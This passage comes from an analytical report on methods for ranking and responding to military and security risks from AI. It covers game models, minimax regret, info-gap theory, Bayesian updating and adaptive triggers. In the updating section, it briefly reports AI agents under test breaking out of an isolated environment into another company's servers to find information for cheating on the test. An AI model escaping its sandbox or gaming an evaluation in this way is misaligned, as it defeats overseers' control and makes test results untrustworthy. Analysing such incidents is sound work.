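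Past success rates can also mislead a defender about which type of attack to defend against, because they depend partly on the skill of the teams used. In another of their examples, attacks of type A have succeeded 46 per cent of the time and attacks of type B only 11 per cent, but the attacker has both elite and ordinary teams and has mostly used the elite teams for A.

| Team | Success rate, type A | Success rate, type B |
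|---|---|---|
| Elite | 50% | 91% |
| Ordinary | 5% | 10% |
| Both together | 46% | 11% |

For each kind of team, B is about twice as likely to succeed. If the defender strengthens its defences against A and pushes the attacker towards B, more attacks will succeed. The defender's data were accurate but reflected how the attacker had assigned its teams.

Ezell objected that toy examples do not show that other methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They added that analysts cannot account for knowledge that terrorists have but the analysts lack.

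The two sides also disagreed about how well experts predict conflict. Ezell pointed to a US crisis-warning project with a target of 80 per cent accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of the project, which found that models could come close to the target mainly by predicting that current conditions would continue. Such a model is usually right but misses the start of every new war. Brown and Cox also claimed that expert judgements about other nations' actions tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. This is too strong as a general rule, because skilled forecasters have a good record on short-term questions.

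Brown and Cox were right in their main point that predicting an attacker differs from predicting an earthquake, and that one fixed threat figure cannot serve for every defence. But their examples do not refute ranking by expected loss. Every figure in the table of deaths is an expected loss, calculated after modelling what the attacker might learn. Jeffrey's version of expected utility, which uses the probability of each outcome given the act, already requires a separate estimate for each defence. Ezell and colleagues can therefore keep their framework if analysts re-estimate the threat whenever the defence changes, but they cannot assume that intelligence analysts will know enough to do this well.

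Ezell's objection about real problems also has some force, because one method's failure does not show that another works. The National Research Council itself acknowledged that nobody had yet developed full game models for problems of realistic complexity. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) found that the department still used probabilistic risk assessment for nuclear, chemical and biological terrorism.

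### Modelling the opponent's choice

Analysts usually propose treating attacker and defender as players in a game. In the simplest version, the defender chooses a defence, and the attacker sees it before choosing an attack. The analyst works backwards, finding the attacker's best reply to each defence and then picking the defence for which that reply does the least harm. In the two-route example, an attacker who wants to do the most damage causes a loss of 45 if the ministry closes route one, 50 if it closes route two, and 40 if it buys emergency care, so the ministry should buy emergency care.

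This answer depends on knowing what the attacker wants, what it can do and what it believes. A group that cared more about being sure to succeed than about the damage might choose differently, and so might one that had not noticed the closed route. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) lists further problems with standard game theory. The theory usually assumes that the players know one another's beliefs, which is unrealistic when each side hides them. It also tends to recommend expensive defences, because it assumes a ruthless and perfectly logical opponent. Some games have several equilibria, which are combinations of strategies where no player could do better by changing only its own, and the theory gives no clear way to tell which one the players will reach.

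Their alternative, *adversarial risk analysis*, models the problem from one side's point of view. The analyst assigns probabilities to the opponent's possible aims, resources and beliefs. A computer draws thousands of possible opponents from these probabilities and finds the best move for each. The share of simulated opponents that choose a move is the estimated probability of that move. Suppose that when route one closes, 60 per cent of the simulated groups that would have used it switch to another route. Closing it then saves 18.4 units, which is better than emergency care but less than half the saving calculated with fixed probabilities.

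The method is still hard to apply. If the opponent is trying to predict the defender, the analyst has to estimate what the opponent thinks the defender wants, and perhaps what the opponent thinks the defender thinks about the opponent. Experiments suggest that people rarely reason beyond two such levels outside highly structured games such as chess, which limits how many levels the analyst has to model. The analyst may also not know whether the opponent decides by calculation, by habit, or by doing whatever its most powerful faction wants.

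The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) judges that adversarial risk analysis is better suited to a nuclear threat from North Korea than to opportunistic terrorists, because it works best with few opponents whose goals and decision-making analysts know fairly well. Researchers have tested a related model on the conflict between the Philippine government and an armed group on the island of Mindanao. With help from the US and Philippine armies, they simulated three years of moves by both sides and compared the results with what had happened. Nobody could run the same check on a model of nuclear war between two states that use AI, because no such war has taken place.

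### Rivals and military AI

States should be easier to model than terrorists in one respect, because most have written military doctrine that their forces practise for years and that intelligence agencies can often learn. This helps less with military AI. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but the images don't show how much authority a commander has given to software, and the commander might change this overnight.

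A protective measure can also make a rival more dangerous. Suppose a state considers an AI-guided missile defence that would cut the chance of a deliberate attack over ten years from 2 to 1 per cent. The rival might fear that the few missiles it had left after a first strike against it could no longer get through. It could respond by letting software order a launch as soon as its sensors report an attack. If this raised the chance of an accidental war from 0.5 to 2 per cent, the total risk would rise from 2.5 to 3 per cent. With these invented figures, the defence reduces the risk of war only if the chance that the rival responds this way is below two-thirds.

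Even a passive measure can provoke a response. The National Academies give the example of a state that reinforces its missile silos, which may lead an adversary to develop new weapons against them. Such a response could greatly reduce the value of protecting the state's own forces, which was the most valuable hedge in the earlier plan for handling missile warnings.

Even the direction of the effect is uncertain when a measure slows the state down. If a government delays its own military AI for a year of extra safety testing, a rival that was racing because it feared falling behind might feel able to slow down too, but one that was racing to get ahead might speed up. Officials who agree on every fact about the technology could therefore disagree about whether the delay makes war less likely, because they have different beliefs about the rival's motives.

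Governments are not well organised to study such reactions. The National Academies' 2024 report says that, for long-standing reasons of oversight, US intelligence agencies do not collect or analyse information on how adversaries interact with American plans. The people who make strategy are responsible for that work. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, produces a daily assessment of the risk that deterrence will fail, including how adversaries might see American actions. But the assessment's official scope excludes AI, other emerging technologies and accidental launches, so it leaves out the reaction in the missile-defence example.

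### Whether robust methods avoid the problem

Robustness-based methods do not need a probability of attack, so they might seem to escape this criticism. They do not escape it if the scenarios fix the opponent's behaviour in advance. The earlier table of four measures has this fault. It gives biosecurity screening a loss of 30 in the non-state weapon scenario, which assumes that terrorists who cannot buy DNA do not find another way to get a pathogen. Suppose some of them would steal one from a laboratory instead, and the loss under screening is really 60. If the other figures stay the same, the largest regrets become:

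| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation defence | 50 | 40 |
| Crisis channels | 50 | 20 |
| Biosecurity screening | 40 | 40 |
| General incident response | 30 | 25 |

The minimax regret rule now picks crisis channels instead of general incident response. The terrorists' reaction affects only screening, which the rule had not picked before. It still changes the choice because it lowers the other measures' regret relative to screening in that scenario.

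Analysts can fix the fault by letting opponents react within each scenario. For a rival state, they could write several rules for how it responds to a measure: it ignores the measure, copies it, builds more weapons, or gives machines more authority. They would then test every measure against every rule. Analysts need to know less for this than for a game model with a single predicted rival, because they don't have to decide which rule is correct. In Assumption-Based Planning, officials can do something similar by listing "the rival will not automate its response" as an assumption.

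Each rule still rests on an assumption about how the rival will behave, and analysts have to choose which rules to include. If they include too few, they may miss the real reaction. If they include every reaction they can imagine, they will probably find one that defeats each measure, and the test will not help a ministry choose among them. For example, missile defence fails if the rival automates its launches, and a crisis channel fails if the rival uses it to lie.

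Evidence about the rival can shorten the list. Sources include its doctrine, its exercises, its responses to earlier measures, and war games in which people who know the country well play its leaders. The National Research Council notes that armed forces have used models of opponents' decisions for more than 60 years to identify reasonable worst cases. A ministry has few specialists on the rival. Their time is better spent on measures such as missile defence, where the rival's response could turn a benefit into a loss, than on measures such as emergency care, which reduce harm by about the same share whatever the rival does.

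## Whether robust methods hide probability judgements

Analysts can't list every possible reaction by a rival, and they usually leave out the ones they find far-fetched. Critics of robustness-based methods say that this is an unstated probability judgement. Leaving a scenario out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, and counting the remaining scenarios equally has the same effect as calling them equally likely. A ministry that adopts a robust method because it distrusts probabilities may therefore still rely on probabilities that nobody has defended.

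Researchers in the field partly accept this. *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* (2020), from the DMDU Society, the professional body for research on deep uncertainty, explains that modellers first treat possible states of the world as equally likely and discuss their likelihood with stakeholders later. It then describes a study by Quinn and colleagues, *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, which suggests that this starting point is less neutral than it looks. Quinn and colleagues studied hundreds of holders of water rights in the Colorado River Basin under four sets of scenarios: one built around recent conditions, one from climate projections, one from reconstructions of the distant past, and a wide one that spanned the other three. The ranking of users by robustness and the factors that mattered most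 both differed between the sets.

McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, found a smaller effect in the model of a polluted lake. They compared 4,611 pollution plans using scenarios spread in three ways. The plans' robustness scores often changed by more than 10 per cent, but most rules still put the plans in nearly the same order. They also cite an airport study in which a fixed plan did better than an adaptive one over a narrow range of future demand but worse over a wide range. The lake plans were all versions of one measure, a yearly limit on pollution. Measures against military AI risks help in different scenarios, so the choice of scenarios probably matters more for them.

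In the ministry's example, the choice of scenarios affects which option minimax regret selects. Adding more scenarios of a similar kind makes no difference, but the result does depend on which kinds the analysts include. The rule selects incident response from the full set, but it would select crisis channels if the analysts left out the non-state weapon scenario, or biosecurity screening if they left out the AI-assisted crisis instead.

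### Wald's result

The statistician Abraham Wald gave the critics a mathematical argument. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947), he showed that, under fairly weak conditions, for any decision there is a decision that minimises expected loss for some set of probabilities and does at least as well in every scenario. One option *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. Under those conditions, an option that nothing dominates therefore also minimises expected loss for some set of probabilities.

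For example, incident response is the minimax regret choice, and finding it required no probabilities. But it also has the lowest expected loss if the probability of slow adoption is 58 per cent, an AI-assisted crisis 18 per cent, a non-state weapon 13 per cent and rapid AGI 11 per cent. Its expected loss is then 37.24, against 37.30 for crisis channels, 37.34 for screening and 37.45 for disinformation defence. A critic can say that the ministry is acting as if it believed something close to these probabilities, and should explain why.

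With only a few separate measures to choose from, this result holds only if the ministry can also mix them, for example by drawing lots. Suppose incident response left one more unit of harm in every scenario. No other single measure would dominate it, and minimax regret would still choose it, but it would not have the lowest expected loss under any set of probabilities. Drawing lots among the other three measures, with the right chances, would do at least as well on average in every scenario. Governments do not choose such measures by lottery, so a ministry could reasonably ignore that alternative and choose incident response, and its choice would then imply no set of probabilities.

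Even where the result applies, many sets of probabilities can fit the same choice. The pessimist puts the probability of an AI-assisted crisis at 30 per cent and of slow adoption at 50 per cent, and on those figures crisis channels have the lowest expected loss. They would still have the lowest expected loss if both probabilities were 40 per cent. Nobody can tell from the purchase which set of probabilities the ministry believes, or whether it believes either.

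Supporters of robust methods can also use the result. Analysts can work backwards from each measure to the probabilities that would justify it, and leave officials to judge whether those probabilities are believable. Robalino and Lempert did this in their climate study, mapping which strategy was better for each combination of two probabilities: that climate change would do great damage, and that new technology would spread in ways that simple economic models miss.

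In the ministry's case, incident response can have the lowest expected loss only if the chance of rapid AGI is between about 7 and 58 per cent. An official who wants to minimise expected loss and thinks the chance is 2 per cent should therefore choose another option. Even within that range, a small change in the other probabilities can change the ranking. If the chance of an AI-assisted crisis rises from 18 to 19 per cent and the others fall in proportion, crisis channels have the lowest expected loss.

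This is a good reply to the charge of hiding probabilities, because everyone can see and dispute them. It does not help with scenarios the analysts left out, since nobody can ask what probability a missing scenario would need.

### Sets of probabilities as a middle course

A ministry may have some evidence about the probabilities but not enough to settle on one figure for each scenario. It can then work with every set of probabilities that the evidence allows. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, a philosophical assessment of robust methods, point out that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already reports likelihood this way, using standard terms that each stand for a range of probabilities.

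Suppose the ministry accepts the optimist's figures, the pessimist's figures and every mixture of the two. Screening has a higher expected loss than incident response under all of these figures, so the ministry can rule it out without deciding which adviser is right. Disinformation defence is best near the optimist's end of the range, and crisis channels are best over the rest. Incident response is never best, but no single measure has a lower expected loss than it across the whole range.

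The ministry still needs a rule for choosing among these three. If it wants to minimise the worst expected loss, it should buy crisis channels, whose worst figure is 34.5, compared with 38.3 for incident response and 40.5 for disinformation defence. Mogensen and Thorstad object that a rule of this kind gives too much weight to the most pessimistic probabilities in the set. A measure could do well under all the moderate ones and still be rejected because it does slightly worse under the most pessimistic.

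Someone also has to decide which probabilities to include in the set. If the ministry added the optimist's figures with rapid AGI raised to 30 per cent, screening would be a candidate again, because it has the lowest expected loss under those figures. Choosing a range is still a judgement about likelihood, though a range is easier to defend than a single number.

### Good enough for most probabilities

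Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, proposed *robust satisficing* as a standard of rational choice: choose the option that gives a good enough outcome in the widest range of circumstances. Mogensen and Thorstad examine the version that RAND's researchers recommend. They see its appeal, since a policy that is best under someone's best-guess probabilities may be catastrophic under others that the evidence does not rule out.

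Their main worry is about the word "widest". To say that a measure is good enough on most of the probabilities, an analyst must weigh one group of probabilities against another, and these weights look like probabilities themselves. If they are, Savage's objection applies. Someone who is equally confident that the chance of a crisis is 2 per cent and that it is 10 per cent should act as if it is 6 per cent, which is a single probability.

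Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply, which is that the weights would be probabilities only if exactly one member of the set were correct. If the evidence is too thin to support any exact figure, no member is correct, and the weights only show how much of the set supports a given measure. They are unsure how many people this will persuade, partly because RAND's researchers often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that there is a right answer.

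The reply does not work when analysts count scenarios instead of probabilities, because exactly one scenario will come true. Counting the scenarios in which a measure is good enough gives the same ranking as treating them all as equally likely and scoring each success 1 and each failure 0. The satisficing rule in the ministry's example counts scenarios this way, so it contains a hidden probability judgement.

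Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why an option should have to be good enough, rather than best, on many sets of probabilities. They compare the sets to voters. Counting how often an option is best is like an election in which everyone votes for one candidate, so similar candidates can split the vote. If 60 per cent of voters prefer a mixed climate policy and 40 per cent prefer a tax, the mixed policy wins, but if two versions of it stand and get 30 per cent each, the tax wins. Counting how often an option is good enough is like letting people vote for every candidate they find acceptable, which usually avoids this problem.

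Incident response does very differently under the two ways of counting. If every possible set of probabilities gets equal weight, it is the best measure on fewer than one in 200 of them, but it keeps the expected loss to 60 or less on 82 per cent. Screening does so on 91 per cent, so it would win this vote. Mogensen and Thorstad reach no firm verdict on robust satisficing, and accept that some other voting method might be better still.

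### How minimax regret depends on the menu

If the rival refuses to set up crisis channels, the ministry's choice under minimax regret changes, even though the ministry had already chosen incident response over the channels.

| Measure | Largest regret with crisis channels available | Largest regret without them |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation defence | 50 | 50 |
| Crisis channels | 50 | – |
| Biosecurity screening | 40 | **15** |
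| General incident response | **30** | 30 |

Without crisis channels, the lowest achievable harm in an AI-assisted crisis rises from 20 units to 45, so screening's regret there falls from 40 to 15. Ranking by expected loss avoids this problem because, if the probabilities stay the same, adding or removing one measure does not change the expected loss of the others.

Mogensen and Thorstad count this against regret, because how officials divide a policy into options is largely arbitrary. An official who preferred incident response to screening could also manipulate the choice in its favour by keeping crisis channels on the list of options after the rival had refused them.

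Lempert, Popper and Bankes defend the use of regret by arguing that leaders want strategies that will not look foolish in hindsight. This makes some sense for a government, because an inquiry after a crisis would ask what ministers could have done. It could not fairly blame them for lacking a channel that the rival had refused. If the ministry aims to limit avoidable harm, it can therefore switch to screening without contradicting itself, because the rival's refusal changes which harm is avoidable.

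It is harder to defend if the aim is to limit harm itself. In an AI-assisted crisis, screening leaves 60 units and incident response leaves 45, whether or not a channel was ever possible. The refusal may also mean that a crisis has become more likely, which favours incident response, yet the ministry moves away from it under the rule. As a precaution, the ministry should recalculate the regrets without each measure that might fall through. If the choice changes, the ministry needs to justify it on stronger grounds than regret.

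Mogensen and Thorstad would prefer a fixed limit on acceptable harm, especially for catastrophes. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the planet uninhabitable, people would call it a catastrophe even if nothing could have prevented it, but its regret would be zero. With a fixed limit of 60 units, screening and incident response tie for first, with or without crisis channels.

### The dispute over info-gap theory

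Info-gap theory seems less open to the charge of hiding probabilities, because the analyst states a best estimate and asks how wrong it could be. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, argued that the method largely ignores the uncertainty it is meant to handle. He proved that once the range of possibilities extends just beyond the point where the most robust option first fails, extending it further does not change the method's answer.

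Suppose officials guess that a rival has 100 attack drones (all figures here are invented). Plan A fails only if the rival has between 115 and 125, which falls in a gap between two defence systems. Plan B fails against any number above 130. Info-gap analysis ranks plan B higher because the guess can be off by 30 before plan B fails, but only by 15 before plan A fails. Yet only plan A would work against 500 drones.

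Info-gap's results also depend on the starting estimate. In one of Sniedovich's examples, an investor divides money between two assets and needs a payoff of at least 10 per unit invested. With estimated payoffs of 16 and 14, the most robust choice under info-gap is to put 60 per cent into the first asset. With estimates of 20 and 20, it is an even split, and the calculated robustness is almost twice as high. If both pairs of estimates are guesses, the investor has no reason to prefer either answer. Sniedovich concludes that the method is sound only when the estimate is good, in which case the uncertainty is not severe.

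Ben-Haim (2010) replies that the analysis is not confined to the neighbourhood of the estimate, because the range of errors it considers usually grows without limit. He adds that the method does not assume the estimate is right and makes no assumption about which errors are more likely. These statements are accurate but do not answer the objection, because the robustness score depends only on the first failure. Plan A's success against 500 drones therefore does not affect its score.

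Sniedovich also proved that info-gap is a special case of Wald's worst-case rule. Ben-Haim answers that the two can lead to different choices, because the worst-case rule requires an estimate of how large the errors could be, while info-gap requires a minimum acceptable outcome. He accepts that an observer can always describe an info-gap choice as a worst-case choice by assuming a suitable limit on the errors. This part of the dispute is mostly about labels and matters little to a ministry.

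Ben-Haim's best argument is that robustness can be used as a proxy for the probability of success. Ben-Haim (2011) gives the conditions under which the more robust option is also more likely to succeed. For example, suppose the choice is between plan B and a plan that fails only above 150 drones. The second plan succeeds whenever plan B does, so it is at least as likely to succeed, whatever the probabilities are.

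Specialised measures often fail this test. With a limit of 30 units, crisis channels and screening each succeed in a crisis where the other fails, so someone has to judge which crisis is more likely. *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (Ben-Haim, 2012) also cites evidence that foraging animals and financial markets follow robust strategies. This suggests that robust strategies are good bets, since competition removes those who bet badly. But animals and traders make similar choices many times, while a ministry may face a nuclear crisis only once.

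Keith Hayes and three colleagues reviewed info-gap decision theory in 2013. In passages that Sniedovich quotes on his website, under the heading *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*, they reasonably ask users to explain why the method should give useful answers in their case. A ministry could explain this when the uncertain quantity is the false-alarm rate of software it has tested for years, but could hardly do so when it is the date of AGI.

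### Cut-offs for very unlikely catastrophes

Every method needs a way to handle disasters that are extremely unlikely but would be extremely bad. Expected loss has no cut-off, so a risk with a tiny probability can dominate the ranking if the loss is large enough, as with an AGI disaster that would kill everyone, about 8 billion people.

| Chance of the disaster per year | Expected deaths per year |
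|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 |

The survey medians for nuclear war come to between 0.05 and 0.24 per cent a year. At 10 million deaths, the survey's minimum for such a war, that means 5,000 to 24,000 expected deaths a year. An AGI disaster would therefore rank about level with nuclear war if its chance were one in a million, and far below it if its chance were one in 100 million, but nobody has evidence to distinguish between these two chances.

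Someone who ranks by expected loss can answer that 8,000 expected deaths matter just as much when they come from a remote possibility, and that is right if the probability has some support. But the ministry also has to know what effect its spending would have. If officials cannot tell whether a programme would make the disaster slightly less or more likely, for instance by alarming a rival into moving faster, they do not know whether it would save lives or cause more deaths, and multiplying by 8 billion only makes the possible benefit or harm larger.

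Under a worst-case rule, analysts decide which scenarios are plausible instead of estimating the tiny probability. Rapid AGI decided the choice in the ministry's example. If the analysts left it out, screening would only tie with incident response, each with a worst loss of 60. Sniedovich quotes a handbook on worst-case methods by Rustem and Howe, which advises analysts to choose scenarios from "genuinely likely values". The advice is sensible, but analysts have to judge likelihood to follow it.

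Britain's 2019 risk assessment set its cut-off in advance, at roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year for accidents and natural hazards. On the survey's figures, the probability of nuclear war is 50 to 240 times that cut-off, so officials would include it whichever group of forecasters they trusted. Whether they included an AGI disaster might depend on the adviser. At a chance of 1 in 200,000 a year, it would be left out, even though its 40,000 expected deaths a year would exceed the highest estimate of expected deaths from nuclear war.

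A published probability floor lets outsiders see the rule and challenge it, but it ignores the size of the loss. A government could set a lower floor for larger disasters, but it would then have to tell apart probabilities such as one in a million and one in 100 million. For AGI, it would do better to keep the scenario on file whatever its estimated probability, and spend money on it only where there is evidence that a measure would reduce the danger.

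## How priorities should change as evidence improves

A scenario a ministry keeps on file is useful only if somebody revisits it when the evidence changes. For military AI, Black and colleagues proposed changing the method in stages too. A government would begin with measures that hold up across many futures, then model particular risks in detail as knowledge grows.

The best argument for this order is that the early measures can produce the evidence the later stage needs. A general incident team may not be the best defence against any one danger, but it is useful while nobody knows which danger is coming, and its investigations of near misses supply the counts that a risk model needs. A ministry that waited for the model before setting up the team would lack the counts to build the model.

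Civilian AI policy has the same problem, which Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call an evidence dilemma in *Trust but Verify*. Governments that act early may lock in policies that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. California's 2025 law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) is meant to ease the dilemma by requiring companies to publish how they manage the risks and giving government bodies powers to check what they say.

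People who rank by expected loss can reply that a ministry doesn't need to change methods, because it could start with rough probabilities and revise them. That works if officials remember how rough the figures are. A more serious problem for the staged view is that the evidence may never become good enough for detailed modelling. Serious nuclear crises will hopefully stay rare, and AI may change faster than researchers can study it. The ministry therefore has to decide separately for each risk when to start detailed modelling, and for some risks it may never be able to.

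### Tests for changing the method

Before relying on a ranking of risks by expected loss, a ministry should check whether the probabilities that informed people still hold would reverse it. In the example with four measures, disinformation defence comes first on the optimist's figures and crisis channels come first on the pessimist's, so the result depends on which adviser the minister listens to. Once every credible set of probabilities puts the same measure first, the advisers don't need to agree on the exact figures to choose it.

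The ministry should also ask whether anyone has scored enough forecasts of the same kind against outcomes. If an adviser gives each of 20 events a 20 per cent chance and is right, about four should happen. If the true chance is 10 per cent, about two should happen, and luck could easily account for the difference. With 100 events, the expected numbers are 20 and 10, which are much easier to tell apart.

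The remaining test is whether the causal model is stable. If each new version of a system forces analysts to redraw the event tree, they cannot simply reuse last year's probabilities, which were estimated for a different tree. Anthropic (2026), the developer of Claude, had a related problem with biological risks. It supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

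*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking whether a model's simplifications are "true enough" for the decision at hand. A model of reviewers' mistakes might be good enough for deciding how many reviewers to hire, but far too crude for comparing the risk of war with the risk of a pandemic.

A risk that passes all these tests can fail them later. If a rival delegates its launch decisions to software, analysts may have to go back to testing measures against several accounts of how the rival behaves.

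### Updating the probabilities

Under *Bayes' rule*, an analyst multiplies each scenario's probability by how likely the new evidence would be in that scenario, then scales the results so they add up to 100 per cent. Suppose the ministry learns of a near miss caused by a false AI-assisted report. Its analysts think there was a 40 per cent chance of such an event by now if the world is heading for an AI-assisted crisis, and a 20 per cent chance in each of the other scenarios. The optimist's probabilities change as follows.

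| Scenario | Before | Chance of the near miss | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | 70% | 20% | 14% | 60.9% |
| AI-assisted crisis | 15% | 40% | 6% | 26.1% |
| Non-state weapon | 10% | 20% | 2% | 8.7% |
| Rapid AGI | 5% | 20% | 1% | 4.3% |

Crisis channels now have the lowest expected loss, at 30.9 units compared with 32.8 for disinformation defence. The pessimist already preferred crisis channels and now has more reason to, so both advisers choose the same option even though they still disagree about the probabilities.

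This evidence was twice as likely in the crisis scenario as in the others. A ratio of just over 1.6 would have been enough to change the optimist's choice, but 1.5 would not. The pessimist would switch to disinformation defence only after evidence that was more than twice as likely in the other scenarios as in the crisis.

Weak evidence can add up. Two reports that are each 1.3 times likelier in the crisis scenario have a combined likelihood ratio of 1.69, which is just enough to change the optimist's choice. The ratios can be multiplied this way only if the reports are independent, so two reports from the same official count as one.

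Evidence can also change the estimated losses. Crisis channels rank first on the pessimist's figures partly because they are expected to leave only 20 units of harm in an AI-assisted crisis. If the rival ignored most test calls and analysts therefore raised that estimate above about 33, general incident response would have the lowest expected loss.

Bayes' rule only moves probability between scenarios the analysts have already written. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and got into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), OpenAI said the agents were looking for secret information that would let them cheat on the test. None of the ministry's four scenarios describes anything like this. When an event would have been surprising in every scenario, the analysts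 should write a new one before they update the probabilities of the old ones.

### What information is worth

The *value of information* is how much the expected loss would fall if the ministry reduced an uncertainty before choosing. Suppose somebody could tell it for certain which scenario was coming. It would then buy the best measure for that scenario, and on the optimist's probabilities its expected loss would be

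0.70 × 10 + 0.15 × 20 + 0.10 × 30 + 0.05 × 74 = 16.7 units.

Without knowing which scenario is coming, its best option is disinformation defence, at 28.75. Perfect information is therefore worth 12.05 units, the most that any study of the coming scenario can be worth. The next table shows where the saving comes from.

| Scenario | Loss under disinformation defence | Lowest achievable loss | Probability | Expected saving |
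|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | 10 | 10 | 70% | 0 |
| AI-assisted crisis | 60 | 20 | 15% | 6 |
| Non-state weapon | 80 | 30 | 10% | 5 |
| Rapid AGI | 95 | 74 | 5% | 1.05 |

Rapid AGI is the most harmful scenario, but knowing in advance that it is coming would prevent little of the harm, because none of the four measures does much about it. On these figures, the ministry should spend its research budget first on studying the signs of an AI-assisted crisis. For AGI, it would gain more from research into better measures than from forecasting when AGI will arrive.

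Real studies are less reliable than perfect information. Suppose an intelligence assessment would warn of an AI-assisted crisis 80 per cent of the time if one were coming, and 20 per cent of the time if not. The ministry would buy crisis channels after a warning and disinformation defence otherwise. This would reduce the expected loss to 25.9, making the assessment worth 2.85 units, less than a quarter of the value of perfect information.

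If the same assessment gave a warning 30 per cent of the time when a crisis was coming and 20 per cent of the time when it was not, a warning would be only 1.5 times as likely in the crisis scenario. The ministry would buy disinformation defence whatever the result, so the assessment would have no value for this choice. Officials can do this calculation before they commission a study, and it would probably help them avoid a few studies that could not change their decision.

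### When waiting costs more than it teaches

Suppose the expected loss with no measure is 45 units over ten years, spread evenly. If the ministry buys nothing until the better assessment arrives, it expects to lose 4.5 units for each year it waits. Its total expected loss is 27.8 units if it waits one year, slightly less than the 28.75 from buying disinformation defence at once, and 29.7 if it waits two years. Waiting is better only if the assessment arrives within about 18 months.

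The ministry could also buy disinformation defence now and switch if the assessment gives a warning. With a two-year assessment, this reduces the expected loss to 26.5, as long as the ministry can afford a second purchase. When a government can reverse a measure, acting first and learning meanwhile is often the best choice.

Waiting is riskier when a measure takes a long time to put in place. Black and colleagues point out that American and Soviet officials made little progress in their nuclear talks in the 1950s, and that it took the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty a year later. A government that starts talks only once the danger is clear may not reach an agreement before it arrives.

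Sarma and colleagues admit that if the shortest credible AGI forecasts are right, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time. They conclude that governments should start now with whatever they can do quickly. But they warn that people can defend almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe, and that money spent on one danger is not available for another.

Waiting is often better when a deployment is irreversible. Suppose a navy's new weapon-control system would bring 10 units of benefit over ten years, but has a 5 per cent chance of a hidden fault that would cause 100 units of harm. Deploying it now has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 units. Testing it for a year would forgo a tenth of the benefit but would certainly find any fault, raising the expected value to 0.95 × 9 = 8.55 units. If the navy could withdraw a faulty system after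 losing only 10 units, deploying now would be worth 9 units, which is more than testing first.

Some military deployments are harder to reverse than they look. A navy can remove its own software within weeks, but a rival that has copied the idea by then may keep using it.

### Signposts, triggers and adaptive pathways

A ministry that acts while still learning needs to know when to change its plan. A *signpost* is an observable event or trend that shows whether an assumption behind the plan is failing. A *trigger* is a preset level of that signpost at which the ministry reviews or changes the plan. An *adaptive pathway* is a sequence of measures, linked by several triggers, that keeps the later measures possible. Mengesha and colleagues report that this approach of monitoring and adapting already shapes Dutch flood protection, American defence planning and financial supervision.

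Planners can build a pathway in five steps:

1. Find an assumption that the plan depends on and that could fail.
2. Choose something observable that would change before the assumption failed completely.
3. Set the trigger early enough to leave time for the response.
4. Name one person who must report the crossing, and agree the response, the money and the legal authority in advance.
5. Work out what to do if the response fails, and avoid decisions now that would rule it out.

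Under the earlier plan, officers check each missile warning from AI software before they pass it on. The plan depends on officers overruling the software when it is wrong. The ministry can test whether they do by planting 100 false warnings in exercises every three months and counting how many the officers catch.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the plan works as long as officers catch at least 60 per cent. A trigger of 60 per cent would be too late, because the ministry wants two bad results in a row before it acts, which could take six months, and training a second team takes six more. If the catch rate could fall by 20 points in that year, the trigger has to be 80 per cent.

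Requiring two bad results in a row reduces false alarms. If officers' true catch rate is a satisfactory 85 per cent, a single exercise will score below 80 per cent by chance about 7 per cent of the time, but two in a row will do so only about 0.4 per cent of the time. A drop in the true rate to 70 per cent would set off the trigger about 97 per cent of the time.

| Indicator | Level | Owner | Prepared response |
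|---|---|---|---|
| Share of planted false warnings that officers catch | Below 80% in two exercises in a row | An inspector of training who does not report to the software's managers | Install a second team that judges the raw data without seeing the software's conclusion |
| The same share, with the second team in place | Below 80% in two exercises in a row | The same inspector | Take the software out of the warning chain and return to the old system |
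| Time left for checking a warning | Under four minutes, given the rival's known missiles | The head of defence intelligence | Speed up work on protecting the state's own forces, and propose limits on missile deployments |

The second response is possible only if the old warning system still works. Somebody will propose scrapping it to save money now, and the ministry should weigh those savings against the loss of this option.

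The right response can also depend on why officers miss false warnings. They may have come to trust the software too much, or a rival may have learned to deceive both them and the software. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI agent, and many wanted a detailed plan in place before a crisis. The ministry in this example should prepare one response for officers who trust the software too much and another for a deceptive rival.

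All this needs steady funding. Isaak Mengesha, who also led the AI crisis pilot, warns in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) that without it, continuous monitoring of indicators becomes occasional check-ins that give no early warning. False alarms also damage an indicator's credibility and create pressure to relax the standard.

### RAND's proposed triggers for AGI

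In their 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues proposed two triggers for revising government plans that assume AGI is far off. The first is that AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and the second is that they substantially automate more than half of AI research.

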